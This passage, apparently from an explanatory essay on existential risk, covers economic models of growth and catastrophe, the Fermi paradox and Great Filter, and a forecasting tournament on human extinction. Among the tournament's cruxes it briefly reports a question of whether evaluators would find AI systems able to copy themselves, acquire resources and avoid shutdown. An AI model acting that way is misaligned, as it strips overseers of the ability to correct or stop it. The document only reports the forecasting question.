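| Risk in successive centuries | Survival after 10 centuries | Survival after 1,000 centuries | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, … | 16% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, … | 60% | 28% | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, … | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row the risk approaches zero, but catastrophe is eventually certain because the sum 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/18 + ... grows without limit. Lasting survival is possible only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. The first century's risk is the same in all three rows, so nobody can tell from the present level of risk which row applies.

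The same arithmetic applies to the Panopticon. If a surveillance state had a 1 percent chance each century of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance that it would do so within 100 centuries would be 63 percent.

### Can faster growth reduce the total risk?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually improves the odds of lasting survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner began this work in 2019 as a summer research fellow at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed.

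They start from the hazard rate δ, the risk of existential catastrophe per year. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology *A*, then

X = ∫ (δ(A) ÷ dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. At twice the speed, society spends half as long at each level of technology and runs half the risk there. Suppose the world needs a century to get through a stage at which the risk is 0.1 percent a year. Its chance of surviving that stage is about 90 percent. If it gets through in 50 years, the chance is about 95 percent.

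Stopping, by contrast, means staying at one level of technology forever. If that level carries any risk at all, a catastrophe will happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning to the technology of 1924 might be safer for a while, but would force people to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This assumes that risk will fall at higher levels of technology. Otherwise X is infinite and speed cannot help. The reason they give for expecting a fall is that safety is a luxury. As in Charles Jones's model of AI, people who get richer will give up more consumption for safety. Risk would then rise at first and later decline, in the shape that economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model,

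δ = c × A^α × x^β

where *c* is a constant and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving it up for safety. Better technology raises the risk if *x* stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society could reduce the risk by spending all its additional wealth on safety, without consuming less than before.

Whether it spends enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which was also decisive in Jones's model. If γ is above 1, the risk falls exponentially and lasting survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls only in inverse proportion to time, as in the middle row of the table, and humanity is doomed. If γ is below 1, the risk never falls below a fixed level.

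With γ at 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 65 percent chance of lasting survival in the model. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would add about 0.7 percentage points, so moderately faster growth helps only slightly in the model. The risk starts to fall around 2050 only because the economists chose numbers to give a clear illustration.

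The argument assumes that governments buy the right amount of safety for the people they represent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think that governments currently fall far short of this, and concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. A participant in a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, had already identified a likely cause of such a failure: a country that fears conquest may pay for dangerous weapons no matter how rich it is.

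The argument also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. If safety tools and policies don't improve faster when technology does, faster technology can be fatal. In one of the paper's examples, the technology becomes more dangerous while safety measures improve at a fixed pace. Total risk is then finite if technology grows slowly and infinite if it grows fast. Treaties and new institutions could well resemble this example, since faster research does not make diplomats negotiate faster.

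David Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis, objected to an early version of the model. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* explains that this version tied risk to consumption, although new technology plausibly causes the most worrying risks. The 2024 version ties risk to technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that speeding up growth looks less attractive if the coming peak in risk is very high, as it might be with advanced AI, and that society could spend more on safety without changing the rate of growth. In the early version, Aschenbrenner warned that under some conditions an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

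Bostrom's urn fits the model poorly, because drawing a ball is dangerous only at the moment of drawing, while a stock of warheads is dangerous for as long as it exists. If each new technology carries a fixed risk on arrival and development never stops, faster development doesn't change the total risk, since people make the same draws sooner. Running several experiments at once might be more dangerous than running them in sequence, or it might be safer if one precaution, such as testing sewage for new pathogens, covers them all. Stopping development completely would be safest, because the remaining balls would stay in the urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept all of these points.

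One criticism of the urn is that people also draw defensive inventions from it. Vaccines protect against plagues, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory may have made nuclear war less likely. Bostrom allows for this, since in his account a vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, and he wants protective inventions to come first. The strength of the criticism depends on how much time a black ball leaves to respond. A later invention can reduce a danger that persists for decades, as nuclear weapons have, but it would come too late if a single use of a technology destroyed civilization within weeks.

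In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner revise their conclusion to say that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is more cautious than a general case for acceleration, because it implies that growth can also be too fast. It remains a good reply to models such as Jones's, in which society is perfectly safe as soon as growth stops. Finding the best rate would require an estimate of how much of today's danger comes from existing arsenals and how much from technologies still to come, which no theoretical model can supply.

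### The Great Filter

Humanity has only one history, so nobody can count how often civilizations draw a black ball. But if other civilizations exist, astronomers might see how they fared. In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilizations, yet nobody has seen any. This puzzle became known as the Fermi paradox.

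In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that lasting civilizations should be conspicuous. Life on earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a species can spread even if only a few of its members are willing to leave home. He expects the same of technological societies, unless they suppress internal competition. Colonists would put solar collectors around stars or take the stars apart, which would change the stars' light. By most estimates, a civilization could settle the whole galaxy in about 10 million years, and the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. But no alien civilization has settled the solar system, and everything astronomers see looks like the result of lifeless physical processes.

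So at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that fills galaxies must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls the combined improbability the Great Filter and lists the main steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, animals that use tools, the present human stage, and expansion into space. If the hard step is behind us, humanity has been extraordinarily lucky and may have a long future. If it is ahead, something stops nearly every civilization that reaches our stage.

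Hanson concluded that the easier it was for life to reach the human stage, the worse humanity's prospects probably are. Bostrom made the same argument in *Where Are They?*, a 2008 article in the magazine *Technology Review*. He hoped that space probes would find no life on Mars, because if life had started independently on two planets of one star, life's origin could hardly be the rare step.

Life appeared early on earth, but Hanson shows that this is only weak evidence that its origin was easy. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. Those who succeed spend on average about a quarter of an hour on the 10-hour lock and about the same on the 100-hour lock, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. Planets with observers have likewise passed every step in time,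 so we can't infer much about how hard a step was from how quickly it happened on earth.

### Why silence is weak evidence of self-destruction

A rare origin of life would explain the absence of visible civilizations just as well as near-universal self-destruction of technological civilizations would, so the absence alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Self-destruction would also have to be almost perfectly reliable. If a million civilizations had arisen in the galaxy and 99 percent of them had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain, and one would be enough to fill it. An ordinary collapse would not be enough either. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's remark that the thousand years Europe took to recover from the fall of Rome are insignificant for a civilization that might last millions. A disaster that only met Bostrom's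 threshold of 15 percent would delay expansion very briefly on a cosmic timescale, so the absence of visible civilizations is evidence only about disasters from which no civilization recovers.

Some of those disasters would be visible too. An intelligence explosion that went well would give a civilization the means to expand. If it killed everyone, the machines might expand in their place, and Hanson's argument about competition applies to machines as much as to animals. The absence of visible civilizations is therefore evidence that neither outcome is common. A catastrophe can explain that absence only if it leaves behind nothing that spreads, as with a nuclear war or a plague that killed everyone.

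Civilizations could also survive and stay small. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species. But slow growth alone would not explain why we see no other civilizations, because even slow expansion could fill the galaxy in the time available. Every civilization would have to stop expanding almost completely, which is hard to believe because, as Hanson points out, a few dissenters are enough to start colonies.

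### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the empty sky should not surprise anyone in the first place. Estimates of how many civilizations the galaxy contains usually come from the Drake equation,

N = R × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅ × L

*R* is the number of stars formed per year. The next factors are the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, and the share of intelligent civilizations that others could detect. *L* is the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

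Suppose, as a simplified example, that the chance of a civilization at any star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 percent of cases. A few low factors are enough to make civilizations extremely rare, and a calculation that uses only the best guesses leaves out this possibility.

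Sandberg and his co-authors applied the idea to the real equation in two ways. They first recombined published guesses for each factor at random, then replaced the guesses with their own ranges. The widest range by far is for the origin of life, because nobody knows how it happened. If it required a chance arrangement of many molecules, the odds could shrink exponentially with the number of molecules. They therefore gave the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

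| Basis of the estimate | Chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy | Chance that it is alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Recombined published guesses | 30% | 10% |
| The paper's own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same, given no civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The estimates in the last two rows account for what astronomers have observed. These observations mostly change the factor that was least certain beforehand, the share of planets with life. Its middle estimate falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation used, while the middle estimate for how long civilizations last falls by about half at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the absence of visible civilizations mainly shows that life is rare, and is only very weak evidence that humanity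 will soon die out.

The standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgment, and the result depends on it. Suppose all the other factors are as favourable as possible, so that the galaxy is empty only if fewer than about one habitable planet in 100 billion develops life. The chance of this is about 41 percent with the paper's standard deviation, but between 1 and 2 percent with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude. Even the smaller figure leaves the rate very uncertain, and someone who wanted to revive the paradox would have to show that biologists know the rate that well.

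Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that the argument about the filter can change if the factors depend on one another. For example, life might spread between neighbouring planets, or a burst of radiation might sterilize many at once. Sandberg and colleagues tested both possibilities and found modest effects.

A more basic disagreement concerns what people may infer from their own existence. *SIA doomsday* uses the self-indication assumption that finding oneself alive favours theories that predict more observers like oneself. Many more civilizations reach the human stage if life is common and civilizations die young than if life is rare, so on this assumption the filter probably lies ahead. The same reasoning would remove most of the probability that the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues gives to rare life. But Bostrom has objected that, strangely, the assumption would let a philosopher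 be almost certain, without astronomical evidence, of any theory of the universe that predicts a trillion times more people than its rival.

Finding life on Mars or elsewhere that had clearly begun independently would provide better evidence, because scientists could then rule out most of the extremely low estimates of how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that their reassuring conclusion can fail once the uncertainty about past steps shrinks below seven orders of magnitude. Other steps, such as the appearance of complex cells, might still be rare enough to explain the silence. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, extends the warning to any sign of life short of a civilization large enough to be visible across space. The more advanced the life astronomers found, the more of the filter would have to lie ahead.

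## A forecasting tournament on human extinction

We cannot learn how often civilizations like ours die out from human history or from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, so any estimate of the probability of human extinction has to rely on people's judgment. The most thorough collection of such judgments is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election.

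Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described it to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Most earlier estimates came from single authors or hurried conference polls, and often concerned different events. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions. In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in population to below 5,000.

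### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their reasons, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on the most useful explanations, which won cash prizes.

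For questions with answers by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside and rewarded accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by stating what they really believe. The best-known example penalizes a forecast *p* by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true probability is *q* expects a penalty of

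q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

This doesn't work for extinction by 2100. Few people care about a payment 78 years away, and nobody could collect it after an extinction, so someone who wanted only the money should always forecast zero. The rule also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If humanity survives, a forecast of 1 percent scores only 0.0001 points worse than a forecast of one in a billion.

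The institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for the distant questions. Participants gave their own estimates, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer their predictions were. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no such reward. But superforecasters have a good record on short-term questions like these and no record on extinction. If they all make the same mistake about extinction, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting that mistake. Participants also earned no direct reward for their own estimates, which are the headline results.

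### Twenty and nine percent, six and one

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' medians by cause beside the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020). The experts in each row of the table are specialists in that danger, except in the last two rows. A dash marks a missing figure.

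| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.01% |
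| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

The pathogen figures come from a short survey conducted after the tournament. The institute had left the pathogen questions out of the tournament itself because its funders were concerned about information hazards.

Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about asteroids and similar dangers. Both groups could draw on the geological record, from which scientists can estimate how often large objects hit the earth. Karger infers that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything, and that the two groups disagree where there is no such record.

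The superforecasters' median estimates for the five individual causes of extinction add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians need not sum to the total, and the forecasters may have allowed for dangers that nobody listed, but the gap is a reason not to take the decimals seriously.

Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe suggests that they expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, but one AI catastrophe in six. AI experts, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent, expected about one in four. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and much less about how often one would kill everybody. The low nuclear ratio fits the research on nuclear winter, in which even the worst famine leaves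 more than a billion people alive.

### Ord's one in six

Ord's total of one in six is nearly three times the experts' figure and 17 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap arises because Ord estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse or an unbreakable world tyranny as well as extinction, over a period 20 years longer.

The definition cannot explain the whole gap, because Ord and the superforecasters also rank some of the dangers differently. Ord considered engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. They put AI, nuclear and natural risks in the same order. Hadshar writes that they also agree on the ratios between these risks, but Ord put AI at 100 times the nuclear risk and the superforecasters put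 it at about five times.

Ord's figures are one person's considered judgment across half a dozen fields, and he presented them that way. When an expert cited them during the tournament, someone replied that they were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the tournament's medians, which are only the opinions of more people.

### Four months of argument

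The organizers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it didn't. During the tournament, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

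Even this modest movement may not be due to persuasion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the later medians partly describe a different group. News about AI safety during those months could also have reassured some people.

Karger, who read the debates as they unfolded, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. Participants later complained about hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for a reply. One recalled wanting to set up calls to explore the disagreements because comment threads seemed inadequate.

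Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. If they had weighed the evidence methodically, their forecasts should have moved closer together. In support, the researchers report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

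Participants who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088 percent, and among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24 percent. This would favour the low estimates if people who are good at reciprocal scoring were also good at forecasting the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. Superforecasters also know one another and often discuss forecasts, so they can guess each other's answers more easily.

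### What the disagreement rests on

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks to debate only the risk from AI. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, began with a median estimate of 25 percent for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.1 percent. The institute reported final medians of 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI, not because of anything the sceptics said.

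Lack of effort does not explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. In the institute's example, a concerned participant at 25 percent thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2 percent, and if not, it rises to 29.7 percent:

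0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

People therefore expect their own view to stay the same on average, and can expect the other side's view to shift only if they think that side has misjudged how likely the event is.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling this question would close about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. The sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, but it would have raised their estimate about tenfold, to 1 percent. They wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group was more willing to trust an argument with several steps.

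Both groups gave AI roughly a 90 percent chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median estimate of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics a 30 percent chance. Such outcomes included a halving of the population and widespread misery, as well as extinction.

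The groups reached their dates from different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Neither comparison is clearly the right one, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle which is better. In the tournament, too, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influences all the estimates.

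Some sceptics nevertheless considered their own numbers alarming. One remarked that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

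Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
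| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but more wrong about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

Forecasters' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the results give no reason to prefer either the 1 percent or the 6 percent estimate. Karger had half expected this, because forecasters who disagreed greatly about extinction had made similar predictions for the next few years.

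Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its danger. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of the size of this effect. Superforecasters gave a median 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, they had put extinction from AI at 0.225 percent. The experts' figure rose from 2 to 6 percent. The questions differed slightly, but assuming faster progress seems to raise the estimates by a factor of three or four, and it leaves the two groups as far apart as before.

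The two groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. In 2022 the experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. The experts thought AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. Karger considers this difference key to the dispute about risk, because new abilities might transform the economy abruptly or spread through it gradually, under regulation.

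### From 5 percent to one in 15 million

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions. Their median estimates were 2 percent for extinction from AI and 5 percent for extinction from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked again. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

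The second total is 750,000 times lower than the first, although the participants had learned nothing new about extinction. Some chose the lowest odds on the list, perhaps to say that extinction was very unlikely. Percentages may instead raise estimates, because people mostly see them in the range from 5 to 95. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that as an optimist she put the chance of AI causing extinction at about 15 percent.

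Reference odds can also help. Karger asked his interviewer how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then changed her answer to one in 70,000 when he told her the odds for lightning. The true figure is about one in 50,000. We don't know whether reference odds raise or lower estimates of extinction risk, which can't be checked against a true figure. By 2024 nobody had repeated the experiment on experts or superforecasters. The effect would probably be smaller for them because they are used to thinking about probabilities, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter greatly.

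Specialists' forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked the same about every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks.

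The forecasts also depend on who took part. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The organizers recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample. The bias may run in both directions. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks negligible, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part.

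### Averaging 1 and 6 percent

A reader who trusts both groups equally might average their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 1 and 6 percent is 3.5 percent. The geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 6, is about 2.4 percent.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the groups has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that group. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are wrong by some factor, since it differs from each group's probability by the same factor. The choice matters little here but much more when people disagree more. For the 25 and 0.1 percent at the start of the 2023 project, the arithmetic mean is about 12.6 percent and the geometric mean 1.6 percent. For the public's two answers about extinction from any cause, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 percent and the geometric mean about one in 17,000.

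A few people who are certain of extinction can dominate an arithmetic mean, and a single forecast of zero makes a geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares several ways of combining the tournament's forecasts, therefore leaves out the zeros. The institute mostly reports medians, which no single extreme answer can move far.

On the questions whose answers are now known, the median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical participant's, because individual errors partly cancel out. If most people in a group err in the same direction, as they did about AI's progress, taking the median does not remove the shared error.

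### Should such numbers guide policy?

One could argue that governments should ignore these figures. Forecasters can base a probability of rain on thousands of similar days, but they have no past human extinctions to draw on, so "6 percent" may suggest knowledge that nobody has. Officials have also been reluctant to use such forecasts even for ordinary events. Karger cites research on American intelligence agencies, which made little use of accurate crowd forecasts, partly because decision-makers wanted explanations as well as numbers.

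He replies that people who make decisions about these risks already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislature that holds hearings on extinction from AI assumes the risk is large enough to deserve its time, and stating a number at least lets others dispute it.

An invented example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of this century's extinction risk. If we value each of today's 8.3 billion lives at $1 million, it is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds

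10¹⁰ / (0.1 × 8.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1 in 83,000

A government that rejects the programme may believe that the risk is lower than that, doubt that the programme would work, or value the lives less. People who refuse to name a probability are therefore committed only to a limit on the product of the risk, the programme's effectiveness and the value they place on the lives, not to a particular probability.

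In this example, the choice between 1 and 6 percent would matter only if the programme cost between about $8 trillion and $50 trillion. At $10 billion, both estimates are far above the threshold, so the government need not decide whom to trust. The public's one in 15 million, however, is well below it. For cheap precautions, the wording of the question therefore matters more than the dispute between experts and superforecasters.

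Karger recommends running a calculation with each group's figures to see whether the answer changes. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether scientific research does more good than harm once its dangers are counted, and his results depended heavily on which group's figures he used. When the answer changes like this, the forecasts cannot settle the question, and a government that quoted only one group's forecasts would be hiding the uncertainty.

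The tournament's participants agreed more about where to direct resources than about how likely each risk was. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, possibly because they believed work on AI risk was underfunded.
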